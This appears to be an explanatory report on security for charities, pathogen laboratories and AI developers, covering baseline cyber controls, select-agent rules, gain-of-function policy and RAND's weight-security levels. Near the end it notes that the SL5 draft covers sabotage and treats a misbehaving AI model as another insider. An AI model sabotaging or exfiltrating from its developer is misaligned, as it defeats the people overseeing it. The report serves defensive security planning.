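Baseline controls are the inexpensive protections that every organisation needs, whatever it holds, but many organisations lack them. In the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026), only 13 per cent of charities reported controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas, and 28 per cent had noticed a breach or attack in the previous year. The median cost of a charity's most disruptive incident was zero, and the costliest 5 per cent of these incidents cost about £1,000 or more. Charities estimated these costs themselves,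 so the figures may well miss any harm to people whose details were stolen.

The best evidence on individual controls comes from studies of organisations facing real attacks. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* brings together 18 such studies, 11 of them from industry. Many of the studies show only that a control is correlated with lower risk. The paper's authors also have ties to Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data they use.

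Every program, online service and open connection gives attackers a possible way in, so an organisation should remove the ones it does not use. Old websites and forgotten file-sharing accounts are good places to start. The review found this to be the most effective kind of control. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that had tightened their systems' settings and removed unneeded functions were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim, while the figure for the next best control was 2.92. Organisations that moved their email to a cloud service also made fewer claims. However, part of the risk comes from an organisation's size, and changing settings does not remove that part.

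**Installing updates.** Updates stop attackers from using flaws that the software's maker has already fixed. The review ranked the speed of updating second. Coalition's customers were 33 per cent more likely to make a claim if they had one unfixed critical flaw, and 3.69 times more likely if they used software that its maker no longer supported. Updates have become more important since those studies. In the latest yearly breach report from the telecoms company Verizon, software flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in 19 years (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Flaws accounted for 31 per cent of cases and stolen credentials for 13 per cent (Insurance Journal, *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough*, 2026). The change is partly due to how Verizon counts cases. According to Security Point Break (2026), it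 now counts pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust, separately from stolen credentials.

A small charity has reason to treat logins as no less important than updates. If it works entirely in services such as Microsoft 365 or Gmail, the provider updates those services and the charity has to update only its devices, such as laptops and phones. But the charity always controls who has an account.

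**Using multi-factor authentication.** A second proof of identity stops an attacker who has only a stolen or guessed password. Microsoft researchers found that this second check cut the risk of account takeover by 99 per cent. For Google accounts, checks on the user's own device prevented 94 per cent of attacks that began with phishing (messages that trick people into giving away access) but 76 per cent of targeted attacks. Yet in Marsh's study of whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest effect of 11 controls.

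These results are compatible. An organisation with 50 accounts that leaves two unprotected has covered 96 per cent of them, but an attacker who tries them all can get in through either of the two. Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers. An organisation should therefore cover every account, including shared mailboxes, and prefer passkeys or physical security keys. A person can type a six-digit code into a fake login page, and the attacker can use it at once on the real one. A passkey works only with the website the user created it for, so an attacker can't capture it through a fake page. Codes sent by text message are weaker but far better than no second step. Only 38 per cent of British charities require two-factor authentication.

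**Each account should have its own password**, because attackers try passwords stolen from one website on many others. A password manager makes this practical. Rick Wilhelm of Public Interest Registry, which runs the .org domain, warns in *How nonprofits can make smarter cybersecurity decisions with limited staff* that free versions usually lack features for teams, so a paid one may be worth the money. NCSC advises against making people change passwords on a fixed schedule, but an organisation should change a password promptly if it suspects someone has stolen it.

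**Closing leavers' accounts and limiting the use of administrator accounts.** Once an account is closed, neither the former employee or volunteer nor anyone who stole their password can misuse it. The evidence for closing accounts is mostly common sense, plus the view of experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even amateurs could exploit former employees. Single sign-on, which lets people reach many services through one account, makes it quicker to remove access. Administrators need a separate account for administrative work because malicious software usually gets the same powers as the account that opened it. In NCSC's example, ransomware (software that encrypts files and demands payment) spreads much further because a user opened it while logged in as an administrator.

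A backup lets an organisation recover from ransomware, a broken laptop or an accidental deletion. At least one copy should stay disconnected so that an intruder who reaches the main files cannot destroy it too, and someone should practise restoring from it. NCSC recommends backups but does not require them for Cyber Essentials, which is one reason to use IG1 as the fuller list. Backups do not help if a thief threatens to publish the files, and they create more copies of any dangerous information.

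**Protecting devices.** Modern computers usually include a firewall, which blocks unwanted connections, and malware protection, which blocks many known malicious programs. A screen lock stops casual use of a lost laptop, and disk encryption stops a thief from reading the drive in another computer. Cyber Essentials requires a screen lock but not disk encryption.

**Checking unusual requests.** Phishing reached 25 per cent of British charities in the survey year, and it was the only kind of attack noticed by 57 per cent of the charities that noticed any. Filters and passkeys help, but neither stops an employee from emailing a participant list to someone posing as a colleague. Staff should confirm any unexpected request for money, files or access through a number or channel they already have. This takes a phone call, and it works only if staff don't get into trouble for delaying a request, even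 one from the director.

### Help for organisations at high risk

State-backed attackers target some charities, think tanks and journalists, despite these groups' small budgets. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Canada, Estonia, Finland, Japan and Britain published *Mitigating Cyber Threats with Limited Resources*, a guide for civil society. Most of its advice matches the baseline above, with more emphasis on phishing-resistant logins, careful choice of suppliers and a rehearsed plan for incidents. It also advises people to limit what they reveal about themselves online, because attackers study their targets before writing to them. Organisations that work on biological or AI risks have good reason to follow the guide, even if nobody has attacked them yet.

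Large technology companies offer extra protection, much of it free, to users at high risk of attack. Google's Advanced Protection Program requires a passkey or security key, restricts which other apps can read a user's data and checks downloads more strictly. Apple's Lockdown Mode blocks most types of message attachment and turns off some other features that spyware makers have exploited. Microsoft set up AccountGuard to warn eligible political and non-profit organisations about attacks by states. Cloudflare's Project Galileo protects the websites of vulnerable public-interest groups against floods of traffic meant to knock them offline.

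The people who most need these programmes are those whose accounts an attacker could use to reach others, such as directors, event organisers and grant officers. They should enrol their personal accounts too, since an attacker who cannot get into their work accounts will try those next. The drawbacks are that some apps stop working and recovering a lost account takes longer.

### Matching standards to assets

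The table starts from the highest FIPS 199 rating that remains on a system after the organisation has deleted or isolated what it can. The matching requires judgement, because these standards do not use RAND's attacker classes.

| Highest rating left on the system | Controls to use | Outside check worth paying for | Attacker in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Baseline controls, then the rest of IG1 | None, unless a partner requires one | OC1 |
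| Moderate | IG1 in full, with measures from IG2 where staff can maintain them | Cyber Essentials, or Plus if others depend on the organisation; ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 if customers demand it | OC2 |
| High, with harm limited to a few people | A separate system that follows SP 800-171 or IG3, plus backups | An independent test of that system | OC3 |
| High, with possible mass harm | SP 800-171 plus selected SP 800-172 requirements, and any standard specific to the asset | A specialist assessment that includes insiders and physical access | OC4 |

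Organisations in the last row need more than a general standard. Laboratories also need rules for physical materials, and AI developers can use an SL5 standard built on NIST's wider catalogue of controls.

These standards help an organisation protect information it has already decided to restrict. None of them was written for information hazards, and they include no method for deciding whether a paper, a talk or a reading list is safe to share.

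## Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens

A pathogen laboratory needs to protect its email and files like any other organisation, but it also needs to secure freezers of material that can infect people. Outsiders often judge its security by its biosafety level, which describes its precautions against accidental infection and release.

### What biosafety levels measure

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) describe four biosafety levels in a manual known as the BMBL. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below.

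| Level | Agents it suits | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill | Handwashing, an ordinary bench, no eating or drinking |
| BSL-2 | Agents of moderate danger, such as salmonella | Limited access during work, safety cabinets for tasks that create splashes or fine droplets |
| BSL-3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards |
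| BSL-4 | Agents that are often fatal and have no proven vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Suits with their own air supply or sealed cabinets, in an isolated zone |

A laboratory's biosafety level (BSL) depends on how an agent infects people and what the staff plan to do with it. Inward airflow keeps microbes from drifting out of the room, but it does not stop a scientist from carrying them out. Some BSL-3 and BSL-4 features, such as locked doors, also help prevent theft, though that is not their main purpose.

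A pathogen that needs less containment can be more attractive to a thief than one that needs more. The BMBL recommends BSL-2 for diagnostic work on the anthrax bacterium, which the US government places among the agents most open to misuse. The tuberculosis bacterium usually calls for BSL-3, but it is not on the government's list of agents that need special security. Old stock can be a problem at any level. In 2014, staff clearing a cold-storage room on the NIH campus found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s that had been left unguarded because no one knew they were there.

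### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

FBI scientists found that the spores in the 2001 anthrax letters belonged to a strain common in research and carried an unusual set of mutations. They gathered more than 1,000 samples of the strain from laboratories and tested them for four of the mutations. Only eight samples had all four, and the scientists traced all eight to one flask in a BSL-3 suite at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist there, was in charge of the flask. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case. It based this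 conclusion on the laboratory tests and on other evidence, including his unexplained late hours at work and his behaviour during the investigation.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence at the FBI's request. In 2011 it reported that the genetic results were consistent with a link to the flask but could not by themselves establish the source of the spores. It said the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not explored thoroughly enough. The council did not review the rest of the evidence and took no position on Ivins's guilt.

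Doubts about whether Ivins sent the letters matter less for laboratory security than they would at a trial. The letters contained a research strain, so the material very probably came from a laboratory that held it legitimately, and the sender was an insider or got it through one. The investigation also shows the harm of suspecting the wrong insider. The FBI pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, for years before the government cleared him and settled his lawsuit for about $5.8 million.

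### Select agents and Tier 1

In 2002, the US Congress required laboratories to register if they held any "select agent", meaning a pathogen or toxin listed because it could severely threaten people, animals or plants. Earlier rules had covered only laboratories that sent or received these agents. The list now has roughly 60 entries. CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the programme, and the rules apply regardless of who funds the work. A hospital that finds a select agent in a patient's sample does not have to register if it reports the finding and promptly destroys the sample or transfers it to a registered laboratory.

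A laboratory that registers must name a responsible official, assess the threats to its site, write a security plan and review that plan every year. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* records 196 inspections that year.

**Background checks.** Nobody may handle a select agent without government approval, which follows a security risk assessment by the Attorney General (*Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, Electronic Code of Federal Regulations). The FBI carries out the assessment by searching databases for reasons to refuse, such as a serious criminal conviction. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reports that it denied access to 18 people in 2024. But a database search is unlikely to stop a respected scientist with a clean record, and Ivins kept his access for years after the checks began.

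After the FBI named Ivins, Executive Order 13546 (2010, reproduced by CustomsMobile) called for security to match the risk of misuse, theft, loss and accidental release, with as little harm as possible to legitimate work. Two years later, regulators created Tier 1, a stricter grade for the agents that pose the greatest risk through misuse. The Department of Agriculture's part of the change, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002 Biennial Review and Republication* (Federal Register, 2012), put the anthrax bacterium in Tier 1 along with the foot-and-mouth virus, which rarely infects people but could devastate farming.

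Under the eCFR rules on security plans, a Tier 1 laboratory must assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep assessing it afterwards. Staff must also report any problem, their own or a colleague's, that could make that person's access unsafe. Ivins's case is the main argument for these requirements. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts, which studied his medical records with a federal court's permission, concluded that his psychiatric history should have kept him out of such work. However, the panel had hindsight, and a laboratory has to judge people who have done nothing wrong.

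Screening staff for potential attackers is difficult because attackers are so rare. Suppose 10,000 people have access to dangerous pathogens and one of them plans an attack. An assessment that flags four out of five attackers, but only one in a hundred innocent people, will probably flag the attacker along with about 100 innocent people, so the chance that any one flagged person is the attacker is less than 1 per cent. A flag is therefore a reason to talk to someone, offer help or temporarily suspend access, and very rarely a reason to accuse anyone. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, judged a formal national reliability programme unnecessary, partly because there was little evidence that such programmes work.

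Tier 1 agents must be behind at least three physical barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, unless the barriers would delay an intruder until they arrive. The barriers need good alarms because delaying an intruder helps only once someone has noticed the intrusion. Barriers and alarms don't stop an approved employee, so the rules also require records of who enters and leaves the areas where select agents are kept.

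Laboratories must keep an accurate list of select agents in long-term storage. They must audit the relevant stock when a collection moves, when a principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss. Counting vials may not reveal missing material, because microbes multiply and a small amount can go missing without changing the number of vials. An inventory still shows a laboratory what it has. In 2009 the Fort Detrick institute suspended most of its research to check its freezers and found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its database.

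**Information and computer security.** Like NIST's standards, the eCFR definition of information security covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. The security plan must restrict connections to the computers that manage security, give users only the access their jobs require, provide for software updates, and explain what happens if electronic locks or cameras fail.

Laboratories without select agents have only voluntary advice on information security, set out in the BMBL and summarised in *Information Security*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. Examples of sensitive information include security plans, access codes, lists of agents and storage locations. The BMBL recommends written policies for identifying, marking, handling and storing such information, including copies on memory sticks. Pathogen data raise a further problem because of what AI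 developers could do with them, which the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels address separately.

### WHO's guidance and ISO 35001

WHO wrote its 2024 guidance for individual laboratories and national regulators, and neither has to follow it. A laboratory can work through it in this order:

1. Adopt a biosecurity policy, appoint a biosafety officer (who may also handle security), and set up a committee to review planned work.
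2. Separate "high-consequence material", which could do the most damage, from other "biosecurity-relevant material", which still matters if someone steals or misuses it. Equipment and information can belong on the second list.
3. Assemble a team to assess how things could go wrong, including break-ins, problems with staff, computer attacks and deliberate misuse.
4. Look for ways to make the work itself less risky.
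5. Choose controls for the remaining risk. These cover staff, buildings, stock, waste, information and transport.
6. Prepare for emergencies, including the possible need to destroy high-consequence material quickly, and investigate incidents when they happen.
7. Review the assessment and the controls, especially after an incident or a change in the work.

WHO treats information security and cybersecurity as part of biosecurity, with their own types of incident and controls. The disposal section of its guidance covers devices, information and software as well as biological waste. A laboratory that sells an old sequencing machine should therefore erase its stored results as well as disinfect the casing.

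A hypothetical university laboratory operates at BSL-2, with 3,000 vials and 12 staff. Staff identify 40 vials that would interest a serious thief. They destroy 30 that nobody has used in years and move the other ten to a locked freezer that only three people can open. They also remove the freezer's location from a shared spreadsheet and disconnect the door locks from the network that visitors use. These changes make the laboratory much harder to steal from without changing its biosafety level.

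ISO 35001, an international standard published in 2019, turns similar advice into a management system for biosafety and biosecurity. The laboratory first decides what the system covers and which laws and outside parties it must take into account. Senior managers then set a policy and give named people responsibility for it. The laboratory identifies hazards and threats, assesses the risks and plans how to reduce them, then provides the money, training and records needed to carry out the plan. Day-to-day operations must include physical security, an inventory, safe waste disposal, controlled transport and emergency plans. Finally, the laboratory audits itself, has managers review the results and corrects what went wrong.

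The standard requires a laboratory to identify and protect sensitive information, but largely lets the laboratory choose its computer controls. IG1, the basic set of CIS Controls, can supply those controls. As with ISO/IEC 27001, the laboratory decides how much risk is acceptable, so a customer should ask which kinds of thieves the laboratory planned for.

### Canada's broader licensing system

Canada regulates many more laboratories than the United States does under its select agent rules. Since December 2015, Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act has required a licence for most work with human pathogens in Risk Group 2 or above. Risk groups rank microbes by the danger they pose to individuals and the public, and Risk Group 2 includes many of the microbes found in an ordinary BSL-2 laboratory. Stricter requirements apply to a shorter list of "security sensitive biological agents", including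 a government security clearance for people with access to them.

The Canadian law also covers unlisted microbes that are dangerous enough to belong in Risk Group 2, 3 or 4. A laboratory that discovers or creates such a microbe needs a licence for it straight away. The drawback is that many laboratories with fairly ordinary microbes must also apply for licences.

Security clearances are not foolproof, in Canada or elsewhere. In January 2021, Canada's national microbiology laboratory in Winnipeg, which has BSL-4 facilities, dismissed two scientists who had held clearances. Government documents released in 2024 show that investigators had concluded that the two had undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions.

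### US oversight of dangerous research

The select agent rules determine who may hold an agent. Separate policies, which have changed repeatedly since 2024, determine which experiments the US government will fund.

Earlier policies focused on a short list of agents and on experiments that could create a potential pandemic pathogen. In May 2024 the White House combined and extended these policies. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though the rules were narrower than those proposed the previous year. COGR, an association of research institutions, objected that the policy vastly expanded the range of agents and experiments needing review and substantially increased the burden on researchers.

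The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous "gain-of-function" research (work that gives an agent new or stronger abilities) and set a 120-day deadline for a new policy. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline. It replaces the 2024 policy and its predecessors but leaves the select agent rules unchanged.

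The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which has to meet two conditions. The work must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes:

- making an agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms (built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules);
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection;
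- helping it survive or spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The work must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, for example to public health, farming or national security. The policy counts information hazards as one such harm. The ban excludes purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person the government has designated as a concern.

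Research that might produce one of the outcomes, without a substantial risk of doing so, is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. The government may fund it after a new independent body has confirmed that it does not fall under the ban. The process has several stages:

1. The principal investigator decides whether the proposal meets either definition and signs a statement.
2. If it might, the investigator and a review group of at least five people at the institution weigh its risks and benefits.
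3. If an agency is considering funding the work, they prepare a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the research within the rules. The plan can include cybersecurity, restricted access to the laboratory and limits on what the researchers share.
4. The independent body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The institution checks the plan at least once a year. If the work may have crossed into the banned category, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

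An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for new federal life sciences money for up to five years. The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of investigators' statements that their work is not covered. Even at that maximum, three-quarters of wrong statements would go unaudited, so the system depends heavily on investigators recognising and admitting problems.

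The old suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the independent body. The policy gives the deadline for the guidance as 120 days in one place and 180 in another, which means 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported a planned start in mid-November. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused until the agency had set its own requirements. A newsletter published on 17 November by the law firm Jones Day (2026) described the July policy but did not mention any agency guidance. The 2024 policy has therefore ended, but much of its replacement is not yet in operation.

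NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend the agency's biosafety rules, which were written for work with engineered genetic material, to all biohazards, while cutting paperwork for low-risk research. The draft would require institutions to report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, but only certain incidents at BSL-2. That makes sense for accidents but would be a poor rule for thefts, since a thief may find something valuable at BSL-2. People report both accidents and thefts more when they do not fear punishment for honest mistakes.

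Laboratory security does little to stop someone who buys the ingredients elsewhere. In late 2026 the US government imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a headline in Homeland Security Newswire.

### Lists or judgement

A list makes rules easy to follow and compliance easy to check, but it lags behind new pathogens. The virus that causes SARS emerged in the winter of 2002–03, and US regulators did not add it to the select agent list until 2012. An engineered microbe may not even have a name to list. Lists also cover safe work, so a laboratory studying a harmless property of a listed agent may face much of the same paperwork as one studying how the agent kills. Regulators can exclude weakened strains, but someone has to apply for the exclusion and wait for a decision.

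Advocates of risk-based review want experts to assess what an experiment could produce, whatever organism it starts with. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes case-by-case review of the grey areas because no set of lists could cover everything biologists might do. A risk-based rule can also exempt a harmless experiment on a notorious organism. The July policy works this way in principle, because it bans an experiment that produces one of the seven outcomes only if the experiment could also cause serious harm to society.

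Critics reply that researchers cannot predict what the experts will decide. The policy counts an outcome as potential if specialists would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but it does not define the "substantial risk" that makes research illegal to fund. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* calls the distinction critical because only one of the two categories can be funded. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, thinks the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warns that shutting down research in such broadly defined categories will weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

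The suspensions under the 2025 order give these worries some support. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the other projects concerned antibodies not directly connected to a pathogen. But agencies chose which projects to pause by applying a vague order quickly, before the new policy existed, so the pauses do not yet show how the independent body will judge projects.

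Lists suit decisions that must be made immediately, such as when a guard, an inspector or a freezer manager needs to know whether a particular vial requires three barriers. Expert review suits proposed experiments, because a committee has weeks to use its judgement about a result that does not exist yet. WHO recommends a hybrid approach to regulating high-consequence material, and Canada's law, which lists microbes and also provides for unlisted ones, is one working example. The United States now has a list for possession and expert review for experiments, but the review applies mainly to institutions that take federal money. Private funders can impose their own review.

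The two systems can leave a gap when an approved experiment unexpectedly produces something more dangerous than it started with. The new microbe may not be on any list, and it goes into the same freezer as everything else. A laboratory can close that gap by deciding before the work begins what result would make it stop the experiment, where it would lock up the new microbe and who would have access.

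## Companies that develop advanced AI models

The theft of model weights can be harder to notice than a missing laboratory vial, because the thief takes a copy and the developer still has every file. The only sign of the theft may be in the developer's logs. Anyone who steals the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon can use it without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring.

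### RAND's five security levels

In RAND's 2024 scheme for protecting weights, each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical measures it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Multi-factor login, limits on who can open sensitive files, regular updates, commercial security products | No set number |
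| SL2 | Most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | No set number |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, the requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, occasional integrity tests for staff | 4 |
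| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material | 8 |

RAND says an SL3 system can "likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, but for SL5, the highest level, it says only that a company could plausibly claim this. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not currently possible and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

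SL1 and SL2 are mostly good ordinary practice, applied everywhere. SL2 requires weights to stay on servers, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says researchers sometimes still have them on their own laptops. SL2 also does not cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

SL3 reduces that risk by changing how staff use the weights. Researchers send instructions to a program with limited functions, which runs the model and returns the results, so fewer people need direct access to the file. An intruder who takes over a researcher's laptop can do no more than the researcher could.

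At SL4, a company's most important protections rely on hardware as well as software. It uses confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data shielded even while working on it, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The speed limit works because model weights are so large. A one-terabyte file would take about 116 days to pass through a connection limited to 100 kilobytes a second. The same connection could carry roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, enough for several hundred people to use the model at once. But a commercial service that sends out 10 million tokens a second needs about 40 megabytes a second, which would let the whole file out in about seven hours. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. The figures above suggest that the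 limits' value depends heavily on how many people the system serves.

The number of layers rises because any one of them may fail. If each layer had a one in ten chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, an attacker would get past two layers one time in 100 and past four one time in 10,000. In practice, one administrator may control several layers, so a company has to check that no single person or password can open them all.

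A model is only as secure as its least protected copy. A company may use the same weights for research, internal work and a public service, and a customer may also run a copy at its own site. If the company protects its copies at SL4 but the customer protects its copy at SL2, the model's security level is SL2.

### How RAND judged the attack routes

RAND's researchers identified 38 routes that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. The routes fall into nine groups, covering software flaws, stolen logins, suppliers, break-ins, recruiting staff and other methods. The researchers included a route if they found a real case of it, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that were not public.

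The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and six from government national security work. Experts scored how feasible each route was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers then showed them provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where the experts could debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of routes. Because some gave ranges or verbal answers, the published scores are rounded estimates of the central opinion, not true averages. The researchers also disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted.

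Each score applies to a single operation, but the risk grows with repeated attempts. If each operation had a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeded would be 89 per cent.

The scores helped determine the security level for each measure. A defence against an attack route generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that route. Eight routes scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered those routes.

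All these scores are expert estimates, not measured breach rates. RAND did not compare thefts from companies at different levels, so its study does not show how much safer SL3 is than SL2. The estimates are also less reliable for the higher levels. Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND suspects its scores understate the threat from states, because most successful state operations never become public.

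### Levels for know-how

Know-how needs its own security levels because it can leak through conversations as well as computers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 attack routes in the same nine groups as the 2024 study. Six of the routes are new, including leaks through former employees, conversations that draw out secrets, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder.

They then defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, using the same five attacker classes. A company first needs suitable protection for its weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. The measures below are in addition to that protection.

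| Level | Typical additions for know-how |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on important devices, private AI systems for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers, no sensitive details over insecure channels |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, labels on sensitive documents, monitoring for insiders, no personal devices for AI research |
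| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, soundproof rooms, travel rules, checks on publications, remote work only from approved places |
| ISL5 | Nobody in more than one top compartment, no remote work on protected know-how, security clearance or its equivalent, living quarters on site |

Compartmentalisation, the main principle behind these levels, means dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. If 200 researchers know all five parts of a training method, any one of them could leak the whole method. If the company instead splits the researchers into five teams of 40, each knowing one part, a thief needs a source in every team or one of the few managers who know the whole method. This division can hinder research, because understanding the other parts often helps a researcher improve their own.

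The experts rated human channels highly feasible for every attacker class, from OC1 to OC5. These channels include careless talk and former employees, which take little skill to exploit. The rating does not mean that an amateur could easily plant a spy, which RAND's experts in 2024 saw as mainly a method for states. For the 2026 scores, experts answered yes or no to whether a route was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore shows broad agreement that a route could work, but is a weaker indication of how often it would.

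A company can choose different security levels for its model weights and its know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. This can make sense, because SL4 for weights mostly changes how the company runs its computers, whereas ISL4 for know-how changes how everyone there works and travels. Many techniques also lose their value quickly, some within weeks, as rivals discover them independently. The choice is harder to defend if the company has a technique that would, for years, let a well-equipped rival build equally dangerous models.

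### The SL5 standard

RAND's levels describe what protection should achieve and give examples of measures, but they are not a standard that an auditor could apply. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, published a first draft of a standard for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the large catalogue of controls used for many US government systems. An overlay lists only additions and changes, so a company would still need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

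The draft has five parts:

- **Network.** The protected network has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the weights sit in still more isolated "enclaves", each in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.
- **Buildings.** Facilities follow an applicable part of the US intelligence agencies' construction rules for secure rooms, including shielding against stray signals.
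- **Machines.** AI chips run only approved code and protect the model even if an intruder controls the computer around them.
- **Staff.** Five grades of access bring progressively deeper vetting and closer monitoring. The most important operations need two people.
- **Suppliers and data.** The company inspects hardware for tampering and holds outside data in a separate area until it has checked for hidden attacks.

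Thiergart and colleagues start with facilities, hardware and workforce because these take longest to change. A company can install a software update in a day, but it can't rebuild a data centre or design a new chip in a crisis. Chip makers need years to add security features, so a company has to ask for them before a chip's design is settled.

The target is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. An earlier description of the project, SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gave three to six months and warned that automated AI research would probably arrive before SL5. The draft is mainly for companies that are close to automating AI research, since a stolen model that can do such research could help the thief build better ones. It covers sabotage as well as theft, and treats a misbehaving AI model as another kind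 of insider.

Each company decides which of its models need this protection, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows the standard without checking whether it has left out a dangerous model. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the draft, do not know whether private vetting can keep out the agents of a capable state, or whether any long-distance connection can be made safe enough for one training run to use several sites. If no connection is safe enough, companies might have to carry data between buildings on encrypted drives, which could make such training impractical.

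According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, companies could already use proven technology to build very secure centres for running finished models, though these would have limited connections and fixed software. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, wants the US government to help with the remaining work needed to reach Security Level 5 (SL5). His *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme on hardware, software, staff and facilities, so that SL5 is available if the country decides it needs it.

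Work on lower levels has also moved towards formal standards. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres at a July workshop. In the same month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft on the threats to these centres and the gaps in their protection. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft's recommendations as basic. General data centre standards are a poor substitute because the monitoring methods used in ordinary offices may not cope with the volume of data in AI systems, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out.

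### How companies tie security to biological ability

The leading companies test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, compare the result with a threshold set in advance, and tighten security if the model reaches it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this as an if-then commitment. If a model's knowledge of biology could help create dangerous weapons, stricter safeguards should follow, including protection against theft of the model's weights.

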